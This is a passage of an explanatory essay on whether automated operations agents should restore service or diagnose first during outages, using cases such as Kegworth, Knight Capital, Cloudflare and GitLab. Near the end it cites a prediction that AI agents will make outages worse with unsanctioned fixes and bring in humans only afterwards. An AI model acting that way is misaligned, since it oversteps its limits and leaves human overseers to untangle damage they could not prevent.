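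The switch fixed the fault but caused a new problem in the largest regions. As copies of Service Control restarted in us-central1, in Iowa, they all read from the same database and overloaded it. Google had not programmed them to wait for a random, increasing time between attempts, which would have spread out the load. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at once and send some traffic to other databases. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's preliminary report (2025) gives slightly different times, with us-central1 recovering three hours after the outage began and an hour after the other regions.

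The blogger Hochstein (2025) points out in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* that a system runs in a different mode while it is recovering, and that engineers can rarely test that mode. Even with the right diagnosis and fix, an agent could therefore prolong an outage by restarting everything at once. The outage might also disable the monitoring the agent relies on. In the Google incident, some customers' monitoring ran on Google Cloud and failed with it, and Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page.

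### When restoring service makes things worse

For cascading failures, however, Google tells engineers to identify the source before they restart any servers. A restart can free servers that are stuck waiting for one another. But if servers are slow because their caches (stores of recently used data) are empty, restarting more of them empties more caches and worsens the overload. The two faults can look alike on a graph of response times.

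Draining traffic from one location can overload the locations that receive it. According to Google Cloud, a cable fault on 20 October 2026 cut power to one of the three zones in its europe-west2 region in the UK. Emergency generators didn't start because their controller treated a disconnected power line as a working supply. Google's routing systems and customers' own software then moved work to the other two zones, which ran short of capacity, and errors spread across the region.

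During the same outage, engineers restarted the messaging software behind Looker, a data analysis product. The share of Looker installations that were down fell from about 45% to 15% within two hours of the start. It then rose to about 35% because the underlying systems were still failing.

Moving traffic can be right even when the destination is crowded, because slow connections are better than none. In June 2026 a fire forced a data centre to cut power to Google's networking equipment in Delhi, and Google sent the traffic through other Indian cities. Demand sometimes exceeded capacity there, and customers had intermittent delays until 26 June.

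Damage to data is more serious, because restoring service can add to it. If a bug is writing wrong amounts into customers' orders, a restart that brings the checkout back also lets the bug corrupt more orders, while every graph of traffic and errors looks healthy. In the UK outage, power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed to recover. Responders held back services that would have made the recovery harder, and did not begin letting traffic return until 11:45. Some customers waited longer, but the delay reduced the risk of losing data permanently.

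### Judging a mitigation's risk in advance

In 2016 YouTube went down worldwide for 15 minutes because of a bug in its caching system. Engineers tried to relieve the servers by discarding some of the load, which set off a cascading failure. Walcer and colleagues conclude that the riskier a mitigation is, the more severe an outage should be before anyone uses it.

The threshold formula gives the same result. The threshold for the shop's $60,000 rollback was 75% when a correct rollback would save $20,000. In a worse outage, where a correct rollback would save $200,000, the threshold falls to 60,000 / 260,000, or 23%.

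In *You can't judge risk in hindsight* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), Hochstein objects to the YouTube lesson. Engineers call an action risky after it goes badly, but not when the same kind of gamble succeeds, and the people who chose it generally couldn't have known how risky it was. This is a fair criticism of any rule that assumes responders can tell how risky each option is.

But they can know whether anyone has tried the mitigation before. Walcer and colleagues also conclude from the YouTube outage that nobody should try a risky way of discarding load for the first time during an emergency. An agent can apply this without judging the risk precisely, by treating a mitigation with no record of successful tests as much more dangerous than one its team uses every week.

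Hochstein also conjectures that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either someone's attempt to fix a minor incident or a safety mechanism that behaves unexpectedly. Hochstein gives no count to support this and couldn't tell whether the June 2025 outage fit this pattern. If the conjecture is right, though, a mistaken mitigation can do the most damage, compared with waiting, in the small incidents that companies hand over to agents first.

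### Overloads that outlast their trigger

Some overloads continue after the fault that caused them ends. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second and customers send 700. Their software retries each failed request twice. Half the servers then fail for a few minutes, and a long queue builds up. When the servers return, they work through requests whose senders have already given up, so every request fails. Retries raise the load to 2,100 requests a second, which keeps the service down even though all its servers are healthy.

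Doubling the number of servers would not be enough, because they could handle only 2,000 requests a second. Admitting only 300 new requests a second and rejecting the rest would work, because even if each were retried twice, the servers would receive 900 requests a second and the queue would shrink. Once the queue was gone, requests would succeed on the first attempt and engineers could gradually let the other customers back in.

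Engineers call this a metastable failure. According to *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper from Amazon, existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures in the public cloud, but the rare metastable ones do not clear up by themselves.

Amazon's outage of October 2025 shows that an outage can last for hours after engineers repair the original fault. Errors in DynamoDB, the database service where the trouble began, ended at 2:40 a.m. on 20 October, but the whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m., according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems with EC2, which rents out virtual computers, grew worse after DynamoDB recovered and lasted about 12 more hours.

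An agent that uses its fix to test its diagnosis may correctly reverse a faulty release, see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the release was not the cause. Before it looks for another cause, it should check whether a backlog or retries are now keeping the service down.

Mitigating without a diagnosis can fail too. Google advises engineers facing a complete collapse to fix the trigger first, or at least work around it, then admit perhaps 1% of traffic, wait until most servers are healthy and slowly let in the rest. If they don't deal with the trigger first, the collapse may recur when traffic returns.

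### Rolling back past other changes

A rollback can also remove useful changes made since the earlier version. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). They expect the problem to grow as companies use AI to write code and aim to make four times as many changes.

Suppose a team makes 10 changes a day and notices a fault two days after the change that caused it. Rolling back to the version before the fault removes about 20 changes, all but one of them harmless. If the team made 40 changes a day, the rollback would remove about 80, again all but one harmless, and some of the harmless changes may have closed security holes.

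Papapanagiotou and colleagues recommend two alternatives to a rollback. One is to use a feature flag, a setting that turns one piece of code on or off without a new release. The other is "fixing forward", or quickly writing and releasing a small patch, which AI can now help with. Both leave the other changes in place, but they need a more exact diagnosis than a rollback, because the agent has to know which of the 80 changes is at fault. A patch is also new code that has never run in production. A company that changes its software faster gains more from finding the cause before acting.

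In the June 2025 outage, for example, the faulty code was two weeks old when it began to crash, so rolling back Service Control could have removed two weeks of other work. The red button turned off only the faulty part. Google has since promised to put all changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It believes a flag would have exposed the bug in testing, but Hochstein asks how Google can know this, since the bug stayed hidden in production for two weeks.

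### Saving evidence before a restart

If a restart erases the evidence and nobody finds the cause, the failure can return. Suppose the online shop has a 30% chance of a second outage that would cost $25,000, and its engineers could prevent it if they had the evidence. Saving the evidence is then worth $7,500, the same as seven and a half minutes of lost sales at $1,000 a minute.

Saving the evidence usually takes less time than finding the cause. Besides saving the logs, responders can take a snapshot of a program's memory before restarting it. Or they can move traffic away from one faulty machine, leave it running for engineers to inspect, and restart the rest. If the shop has 50 servers, setting one aside reduces its capacity by 2%.

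These precautions answer most of the objection about lost evidence. However, a single machine may show nothing unusual if the fault lies in how several machines interact, and an overloaded server may look healthy once its traffic is gone. The agent should then record the traffic between machines before it changes anything.

### When to restore first and when to diagnose first

An agent should restore service before finding the cause when it has a tested mitigation that works for most of the causes it hasn't ruled out and would do little harm if it failed. Moving traffic from a failing region to healthy regions with plenty of spare capacity usually qualifies. The case for restoring service first is stronger if the outage is severe and the agent can save the evidence in a minute or two.

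The agent should diagnose first when the likely causes call for opposite actions. For example, a restart might free stuck servers, or it might empty their caches. The agent should also diagnose first if the service may be corrupting data, though it may need to freeze the system while it investigates. When a rollback would remove dozens of other changes, looking for the faulty change is also worthwhile, as long as someone can turn it off separately.

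But diagnosis needs a time limit. For the shop's $60,000 rollback, a check that is right 90% of the time beats leaving the outage to the engineer only if the check takes less than about 17 minutes. Each extra minute costs the shop $630 on average, because in 63% of cases the release is at fault and the check delays a correct rollback.

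## The Kegworth air crash: a wrong diagnosis that seemed confirmed

If symptoms ease right after an attempted fix, responders tend to conclude that they have found the cause. The pilots of British Midland Flight 92 drew that conclusion on 8 January 1989. A blade had broken in their left engine, but they throttled back the right one, and the shaking stopped. They then shut the right engine down. About 17 minutes later the aircraft, a Boeing 737-400 carrying 126 people from London to Belfast, crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, 900 metres short of the runway at East Midlands Airport. Forty-seven passengers died.

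Trimble (1990), in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*, reconstructed the flight for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch from the flight recorders, the wreckage and the crew's accounts.

### Choosing the wrong engine

The blade broke at 8:05 p.m., as the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet. The damage disturbed the airflow through the left engine, which stalled and recovered several times, thudding and shaking the aircraft. The engine's blades rubbed against their seals, and the air conditioning carried the burning smell to the flight deck. No fire warning sounded. The commander took the controls and asked which engine was causing the trouble. "It's the le... it's the right one," the first officer replied. Nineteen seconds after the shaking began, the commander ordered the right engine throttled back.

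The right engine's readings had been steady throughout. The first officer later couldn't remember what had suggested a fault there, but may have looked at the instruments during a six-second lull between the left engine's stalls. The commander's stated reason for suspecting the right engine was that the smoke seemed to be coming forward from the passenger cabin, which the commander believed got most of its air from that engine. But on this aircraft the left engine supplied some of the cabin's air and also fed the flight deck directly, so a smell on the flight deck suggested, if anything, a fault in the left engine. Trimble doubts that the commander had time to reason this way, and thinks it more likely that the commander accepted the first officer's word. The pilots' agreement therefore probably rested on a single diagnosis.

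If the instruments really had shown nothing clear, the commander could sensibly have throttled back each engine in turn to find the one that was vibrating. A pilot can reopen a throttle in seconds, so trying the wrong engine first would have done little harm. But the crew never tried the left engine, because the result of the first test was so convincing.

### Why the shaking stopped

The shaking stopped within two seconds of the crew closing the right throttle. Trimble attributes this to the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically and had been moving the left throttle back and forth in response to the stalls. The crew switched the autothrottle off before throttling back the right engine, and happened to do so when it had set the damaged left engine to slightly less than full climbing power. At that setting, the left engine could run without stalling, and its fan settled at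 a speed 3% below its earlier level.

The crew's actions therefore stopped the shaking, but slowing the right engine did not contribute. The commander ordered the right engine shut down 43 seconds into the emergency, then delayed the shutdown, remarking that things seemed to be running all right. The crew shut the engine down 2 minutes and 7 seconds into the emergency. By the commander's account, the remaining smoke and smell then cleared, which removed any doubt. The smell had come from the left engine, where the blades probably rubbed less once that engine slowed.

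Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) describe an error in which an operator sees two events happen one after the other, as expected, and takes the first to be the cause of the second. This strengthens the operator's confidence in a mistaken picture of how the system is behaving, even if the events coincided by chance. At Kegworth, chance mattered mainly in the timing, because the pilots made two changes within a few seconds and credited the wrong one.

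Many software fixes also make two changes at once. Rolling back a release, for example, usually restarts the servers. Suppose the online shop's checkout is failing because a program unrelated to the release has used up the servers' memory. If the agent rolls back the release, the restart frees the memory and the checkout recovers, so the agent records the release as the root cause. A few hours later the memory fills up again. The agent could have separated the two changes by first restarting one server without rolling it back. If that server had recovered too, the release would have seemed a much less likely cause.

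The pilots could have run a similar test by reopening the right throttle with the autothrottle still off. The shaking probably would not have returned, giving them reason to doubt their diagnosis.

### The evidence against the diagnosis

The left engine's vibration gauge reached the top of its scale within about two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes, so it was still there when the crew shut down the right engine. The left engine's fuel flow was also erratic, but neither pilot noticed either reading.

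Trimble found several reasons why the pilots might have missed the vibration gauge. The gauge had no warning lamp, and its pointer was a small light close to a larger oil reading of the same colour. The commander seems to have known that vibration gauges on older aircraft were unreliable, and training on the newer aircraft had not covered how much better its gauges were. Almost every engine problem the pilots had practised in a simulator had ended with an engine shutdown.

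Many passengers and three cabin attendants had better evidence than the pilots, because they saw flames or sparks coming from the left engine. When the commander announced that the crew had shut down the right engine, some of these passengers were puzzled, but none of them told the cabin crew. The three attendants later said they had not heard which engine he named. Both the passengers and the attendants had reason to assume that the pilots' instruments would show anything visible from a window.

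About seven and a half minutes into the emergency, the commander began to review it by asking the first officer what the indications had actually been. The commander had mentioned "rapid vibrations in the aeroplane" and smoke when air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a lower altitude and a change of radio frequency. The first officer then began a checklist, more radio calls followed, and the commander never returned to the question. By the time of this review, the left engine was idling for the descent and its vibration reading had fallen, so the evidence was much less clear than it would have been five minutes earlier.

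When the commander added power about four and a half minutes before the crash, the gauge went back to its maximum, and again neither pilot noticed. The left engine lost power less than a minute before impact. The crew tried to restart the right engine but could not, probably because the failing left engine did not supply enough compressed air to turn it. Even with enough air, they probably had too little time.

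The shutdown was therefore a poor risk even given what the crew knew. If the right engine had been damaged, leaving it at idle for another minute while they read the instruments would have done little harm unless it was on fire. They feared a fire but had no warning of one. The manual did not require a shutdown for severe vibration alone, and pilots were supposed to weigh all the evidence first. If the right engine was healthy, shutting it down left them with only the failing engine, which they would also need to undo the mistake. An agent should check for the same weakness before relying on a rollback, which won't work if the software that performs it runs on the service that is down.

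### Three forms of fixation

Psychologists call a failure to revise a diagnosis when contrary evidence arrives fixation. *Behind Human Error*, a study of mistakes in complex work, sets out three patterns that De Keyser and Woods described in 1990:

- **"Everything but that."** People try one idea after another but never consider the right one. Their actions look incoherent, and none of them works.
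- **"This and nothing else."** People stay with one explanation or plan, often repeating an action or rechecking the same readings even though they can see it isn't helping.
- **"Everything is O.K."** People don't react to signs of trouble, or they explain those signs away.

Kegworth best fits the "everything is O.K." pattern. Once the shaking stopped, the pilots believed they had dealt with the emergency and turned to the landing. They also considered only one diagnosis, as in "this and nothing else", but they did not keep repeating a failing action, because theirs seemed to have worked. Apparent success makes the "everything is O.K." pattern hard to detect from outside. A supervisor can count how often an agent restarts the same server, but an agent that has closed an incident too early looks the same as one that has solved it.

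Fixation explains why the pilots kept to their diagnosis for 19 minutes, but not why they made it. *Behind Human Error* says that a person who becomes fixated usually starts with a diagnosis that fits the evidence available at the time. The pilots' diagnosis did not fit even the early readings, and Trimble attributes it to haste.

It is easy to judge the pilots too harshly. *Behind Human Error* warns that investigators who know the outcome can overestimate how obvious a clue was. Some conflicting readings are false alarms, and a person who investigates every one may never form a coherent understanding of the situation. Trimble concludes that only an exceptional crew would have questioned whether throttling back the engine had caused the improvement that followed.

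### Cloudflare's suspected attack

A coincidence also misled some of Cloudflare's engineers during the outage of 18 November 2025, when an oversized file crashed the company's traffic software. They suspected an attack because Cloudflare's status page failed at the same time and errors kept coming and going. Prince reports that in their incident chat, engineers worried that the outage was a continuation of a recent series of large Aisuru attacks, which flood a target with traffic.

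Unlike the Kegworth diagnosis, this suspicion fitted the early evidence. *Behind Human Error* describes "garden path" problems, in which strong early clues suggest a plausible wrong answer and weaker clues later point to the right one. Cloudflare's debugging software made the suspicion more plausible. It used so much processing power to add detail to error reports that responses slowed down, as they might under a flood of hostile traffic.

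Some evidence suggested that the cause was not an attack. Customers on Cloudflare's new traffic software received error pages, while those on the old version did not, although the old version gave every visitor a wrong bot score. An attacker would be unlikely to choose victims by software version. This difference could have led engineers to check Cloudflare's own systems, although they might have suspected the unrelated software migration first. The timing of the errors was also a clue, because the service could switch between working and failing only when a new file arrived. An engineer who noticed the pattern could have asked which internal jobs ran every five minutes.

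Cloudflare has not said how much time its engineers lost by suspecting an attack. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* estimates that finding the cause took two and a half hours and says the team wasted time gathering details of an attack that did not exist. Cloudflare's own timeline shows 2 hours and 9 minutes between the first errors and engineers becoming confident that the file was the trigger. That is an upper limit on the delay caused by the suspicion, because engineers spent much of the time trying to relieve the Workers KV storage service. Those failed attempts look more like "everything but that" than a fixed belief in an attack.

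Prince does not identify one observation that ended the suspicion of an attack. The errors stopped fluctuating once every part of the database was producing bad files, which removed one of the main reasons for it. The bypass at 13:05, half an hour before engineers settled on the bot file, probably also helped the diagnosis, because the drop in errors suggested that the fault was in the bypassed software.

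The Cloudflare team lost time while it suspected an attack, but nothing it did then stopped engineers from sending out the old file once they understood the problem. By the time the left engine lost power, the Kegworth crew had less than a minute left and no longer had a practical way to correct its mistake.

### Ways to break a fixation

*Behind Human Error* reports that when people abandon a mistaken diagnosis, it is usually because someone with a fresh point of view has joined them. This finding comes from comparing cases in which people did and did not correct themselves, so it doesn't show how much adding a person would improve the odds of correction. Teams may also call for help when they already suspect something is wrong, which would make newcomers look more effective than they are.

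Consulting another person may not help if the question is too narrow. At Kegworth, the commander called the senior cabin attendant to the flight deck and asked whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The attendant said yes, which fitted the diagnosis. If the commander had asked what the cabin crew had seen, the attendant might have checked with the three colleagues who had noticed the flames. Trimble recommended joint training for pilots and cabin crew, and suggested simulator exercises in which pilots ask for a briefing on events in the cabin.

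Teams can also have some members assess the problem separately, or appoint someone to argue against the prevailing diagnosis. *Behind Human Error* says both methods may help in principle. Devin Oncall applies the second method in software by using a second agent to challenge the first. But a reviewer that reads the first agent's reasoning may inherit its assumptions, so a company that wants an independent opinion should give the reviewer the logs and metrics before the diagnosis.

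Checklists help only if they are used early enough. The Kegworth crew had one checklist for vibration and another for smoke, but none for both together. They followed the shutdown procedure correctly, but on the wrong engine. A useful check would have come before the shutdown, such as having one pilot read out the same gauges for both engines. Similarly, an agent could be required to list at least two possible causes, and a reading that would distinguish between them, before it makes a change that is hard to reverse. The list would do little good if the agent didn't plan to test the explanations on it.

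Trimble believes the Kegworth crew would probably have chosen the correct engine to shut down if the vibration gauges had included a warning light, and recommended adding one. This judgement rests on one accident, and people can learn to ignore a warning light, as they do other alarms.

Anaesthetists face the same problem when they concentrate on one aspect of a patient's condition and miss a more important one. *No simple fix for fixation errors* (*Anaesthesia*, 2010) draws on experiments with a laboratory puzzle to look for remedies. Researchers can use such puzzles to cause fixation deliberately and test ways of breaking it. But volunteers solving a puzzle don't also have to keep a patient alive, so a method that works in the laboratory may not work in an operating theatre, let alone during a computer outage.

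Responders can also slow down before an irreversible step. After an explosion crippled the Apollo 13 spacecraft in 1970, flight director Glynn Lunney had to decide whether to close a valve on one of its fuel cells. Closing it would leave the spacecraft without two-thirds of its main power supply, even if the oxygen pressure later recovered. *Behind Human Error* quotes an account in which Lunney repeatedly asked the responsible controller whether the pressure might be levelling off, and the controller checked again with the supporting team. Lunney later called this "stalling". Everyone agreed to close the valve, and he gave the order 79 minutes after the explosion. The explosion had already closed the valve, so the questions did not change the outcome, but they gave the controllers several chances to object first.

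## Knight Capital in 2012: a rollback that spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, engineers at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, made a mistake comparable to that of the Kegworth pilots, who shut down their working engine. One of Knight's eight servers was flooding the stock market with unwanted orders. The engineers removed new trading software from the seven that were working correctly, and those servers began sending unwanted orders too. In about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, on which it eventually lost more than $460 million. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

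The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, reconstructed the morning's events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

### The server that missed the new code

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a programme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

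The programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. An order flagged "yes" would go to the new function on a server with the new code, but would start Power Peg on a server without it.

Power Peg also no longer had a way to stop sending orders. It used to count the shares traded for each customer's order and stop when the order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of SMARS and didn't retest Power Peg.

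Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The staged release probably couldn't have exposed the omission, because the programme that used the flag had not begun. Google's faulty quota check stayed hidden for a similar reason in 2025.

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth sent small orders continuously. By the end, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this to SMARS.

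### Why the engineers removed the new code

The SEC does not explain why the engineers removed the new code, but they probably blamed it for the unwanted trades. SMARS had worked the day before, and the trades began as soon as the market opened on the first day that customers used the new function. If the new code was at fault, removing it would restore software that had run for years without this problem.

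Chapman (2026) writes in *The fix-forward trap* that if an outage starts shortly after a release, rolling the release back usually restores service, even if nobody has found the bug. Most incident responders would recognise this reasoning. Chapman worries less about a mistaken rollback than about a team that keeps working on a repair that always seems nearly ready while customers wait for hours.

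The engineers' plan failed because they removed the new software but left the flag in use. Orders continued to arrive with the flag set to "yes", and each server that lost the new code ran Power Peg instead. Flagged orders had been dangerous on the old code since 2005, but the servers had received none before the release. A complete rollback would also have cleared the flag or refused orders for the new programme. An agent planning a rollback therefore needs to list everything that changed with the release, including settings and incoming data, and check that the old version can handle whatever remains.

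### How to tell a bad release from an incomplete one

The engineers thought all eight servers had the new code. They could have tested that belief, and their diagnosis, in several ways:

| Observation | If the new code were faulty | If one server lacked the new code |
|---|---|---|
| Orders leaving each server | Every server with the new code sends too many | Only the eighth server sends too many |
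| Code installed on each server | The same on all eight | Different on the eighth |
| Messages about Power Peg | None | Some, because orders still reach the old code |
| New code removed from one server | That server stops sending unwanted orders | That server starts sending them |

Counting the orders from each server would have been the most direct test, but it may have been slow. Knight did not adequately monitor the orders leaving SMARS, and the unwanted shares accumulated in an account that also held shares from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Staff could instead have compared the code on the eight servers, which would have required no trading data.

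Knight also had evidence about Power Peg before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., early orders for the new programme triggered 97 automated internal emails to a group of staff. The emails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them before 9:30 or used them for the diagnosis afterwards.

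This clue is easy to overrate in hindsight, because Knight had retired the function nine years earlier and its name may have meant little to the people who received the emails. An operations agent would have an advantage, because it could search every message about SMARS from that morning in seconds and then look up Power Peg in the code.

The engineers could also have tried the rollback on one server first. If flagged orders were spread evenly across the eight servers, removing the new code from one of the seven that had it would have doubled the number of unintended orders, while removing it from all seven multiplied that number by eight. The trial would have worked only if someone had been counting that server's orders, because Knight's main risk-monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate figures that morning.

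### Why stopping was better than either diagnosis

Reinstalling the new code would not undo the trades that the servers had made since the rollback, though the rollback must have looked easy to reverse to the engineers. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, put the cost of the episode at about $10 million a minute. That is an average over the whole episode, and the SEC does not give the time of the rollback, so the amount it added to the loss is unknown.

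How confident Knight needed to be in its diagnosis before trying the rollback depended on its other options. It could have disconnected SMARS from the market, which would have ended the unwanted trading whichever diagnosis was right. If the only alternative had been to watch the losses grow, even a doubtful diagnosis might have justified the rollback, because a correct rollback would have saved tens of millions of dollars.

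A correct rollback would have gained Knight only some ordinary business that it would have lost by disconnecting while its engineers looked for the fault. A wrong one would have added millions of dollars in losses for every minute it went unnoticed. The engineers should therefore have been almost certain before they chose the rollback, and their evidence was not that strong.

Disconnecting SMARS would also have caused problems. It normally handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and Knight's customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere. Knight would still have owned billions of dollars of unwanted shares, whose prices could have moved against it, but it would have stopped accumulating more.

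Senior staff could see that something was badly wrong without a diagnosis, because a large volume of shares was building up at the market open in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of stock in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others. At the average rate, its position would have passed $2 million in less than a second. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading, and the monitoring tool didn't display it. Another trading group at Knight did have an automatic shutdown, which halted certain strategies when their losses reached a limit.

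The engineers had enough access to remove software from seven servers, so they could probably have disconnected SMARS. But Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned or for guiding staff through a serious incident. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

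An operations agent would need the same guidance, preferably as a numerical limit set in advance, and permission to stop the system when that limit is reached. Knight could have set such a limit after October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not consider whether its other systems could send orders by mistake.

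### How often fixes make outages worse

Knight's case is famous partly because a regulator investigated it. Most companies write their own incident reports, which are a poor basis for counting harmful fixes. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, briefly reviewed 584 public incident reports to find 15 with enough detail to study. Most explained the cause and the eventual mitigation, often to reassure customers, but left out how engineers detected and investigated the problem. Such reports can omit fixes that engineers tried and abandoned. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023) notes only in general terms that human errors in diagnosis and mitigation affect customers and revenue.

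Sillito and Kutomi added 15 incidents from interviews with eight experienced engineers, bringing the total to 30, and found that a release of code or configuration had set off 10 of them. The chance that a release is at fault should be much higher when an outage begins minutes after it. Still, many serious incidents start in other ways, such as growth beyond what a system can handle.

Releases triggered seven of the 15 incidents from the interviews. Engineers ended three of the seven with a rollback, three with a new fix and one by adding capacity. In one of the rollbacks, a release had failed halfway and left a web application partly installed. The engineers correctly assumed that the release was the cause, without investigating further. Another of the seven resembles Knight's case more closely, because someone accidentally released 12-month-old configurations and several services that depended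 on them failed. These numbers can't give a success rate for rollbacks. There are too few incidents, engineers tend to recall memorable ones in interviews, and a rollback might have ended some of the outages sooner than the new fix did.

### A faster recovery that caused delays

Microsoft also reported that one of its fixes did harm during an outage on 22 January 2026. Email, file storage and other Microsoft 365 services failed for many customers in North America. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* reports that Microsoft blamed high load while maintenance had reduced its capacity, along with another company's network problem. By 4:14 p.m. Eastern time, Microsoft had restored the affected equipment to a healthy state but still had to spread traffic evenly across it, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage*.

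Engineers were rebalancing the traffic in small steps when they made an extra change to speed up the recovery. In an update reproduced in BlueTie's *Microsoft 365 issues* (2026) with a time of 6:23 p.m., Microsoft reported that this change "incidentally introduced additional traffic imbalances" and linked them to continuing problems in part of the affected equipment. The engineers then had to correct their settings while the main recovery went on. The outage lasted more than nine hours, but Microsoft's update does not state how long the change delayed the recovery.

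Unlike Knight's engineers, Microsoft's seem to have understood their problem, which was uneven traffic, but they misjudged what their remedy would do. They also had less to gain than responders do at the start of an outage, because a slower method was already working and the change could only speed up the recovery. An agent should therefore be wary of shortcuts late in a recovery.

### Automated fixes that spread a failure

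Automated repairs can also widen a problem. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), Hochstein discusses Microsoft's review of an outage of about five hours in the West US region of its Azure cloud service. Microsoft had begun a repair to one optical network device. The software that works out how much of the network a repair will affect had a bug, which expanded the job to every such device connecting a datacentre to the outside. A safety check then approved the job because it evaluated each device separately and did not check the effect of taking them all out of service together.

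This repair started the outage, whereas Knight's rollback worsened one already under way. But in both cases, an action that might have done limited harm on one machine did much more when it reached the whole group. Microsoft's engineers had trouble linking the outage to the repair because the repair had failed during its preparation stage and the physical network still looked healthy. Knight's engineers, by contrast, could see a recent change and probably blamed it too readily. Microsoft's automatic rollback didn't help because it relied on the connection that the repair had cut.

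In November 2026, an automatic safeguard spread a failure through Microsoft 365's gateway servers, which pass customers' connections to its email service. A Windows fix installed in July made some of these servers freeze under heavy load. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the system moved traffic from frozen servers to healthy ones, which then froze too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. Moving traffic away from a failed server is normally sensible, but here the traffic was triggering the fault, so every move put more load on the servers that still worked.

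Reversing the July fix was the right remedy this time, but Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the fix was more than three months old. Engineers had to prepare a separate update to restore the earlier code, then bring servers back in batches, starting with Asia Pacific.

In Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein predicts that AI agents will try to fix an outage, make it worse and bring in humans only afterwards. Hochstein worries about this more than about agents meeting an outage they can't handle. The humans would have to untangle the original fault from the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more. Knight's rollback shows how this could happen without any unusual error. An agent could have followed the same plausible reasoning and removed the code from all seven servers within seconds. If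 the agent had been permitted to change only one server and then required to count that server's orders, the other six would have kept working.

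## Deletions at GitLab and Amazon: sorting fixes by how far they can be undone

How much harm a wrong fix does depends largely on how much time and data are lost in reversing it, and on the side effects of doing so. Knight Capital could reinstall the code it had removed, but it couldn't take back the trades. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects for developers, deleted most of the company's live database, and the team then discovered that its regular backups didn't exist.

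### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab.com ran on one live database server, and a standby server copied every change so that it could take over if the live one failed. On the evening of 31 January, a surge of load made the standby fall behind. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) attributes the surge partly to suspected spam and partly to a background job that was deleting an employee's account because a troll had reported them for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC the live server had discarded records that the standby still needed, so the engineers had to empty the standby and copy the whole database to it again.

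One of the engineers emptied the standby's data directory, but the copying program then hung without a useful message. The team changed two database settings, and the program still hung. At about 23:30 an engineer suspected that the failed attempts had left files in the standby's directory and decided to wipe it again. The engineer ran the deletion on the live server by mistake and stopped it within a second or two of noticing, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

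The diagnosis was also wrong. The program was waiting silently for the live server to start sending data, as it normally does. A colleague knew this but wasn't around, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual explained it clearly. The deletion would therefore have achieved nothing even on the right server. It probably seemed harmless because the standby had no data left to lose, so the only real danger was running the command on the wrong machine.

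GitLab's means of recovery failed for separate reasons. The repair had left the standby empty. The daily backup program was too old for the database and stopped with an error each time, and the mail system rejected the emails reporting the errors. Engineers had not turned on their cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough. That left two snapshots made to fill a test system with realistic data. The routine one was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made another at about 17:20 that day for an experiment.

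The team restored the 17:20 snapshot. The test system's disks were so slow that copying took about 18 hours, and GitLab finished the recovery around 18:00 on 1 February. It had lost about six hours of database changes, which it estimates at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Customers' code survived because GitLab stored it elsewhere.

Nobody at GitLab was responsible for testing the backups. The chance that an untested backup will fail can change whether an agent should act. Suppose the online shop's agent could reverse a mistaken fix from a backup for $2,000, but the shop would lose $500,000 if the backup failed. A correct fix still saves $20,000. If the backup is certain to work, the action threshold is 9%. If it has a 10% chance of failing, the average harm from a mistaken fix is 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $500,000, or $51,800, and the threshold rises to 72%.

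### Amazon's Kiro outage

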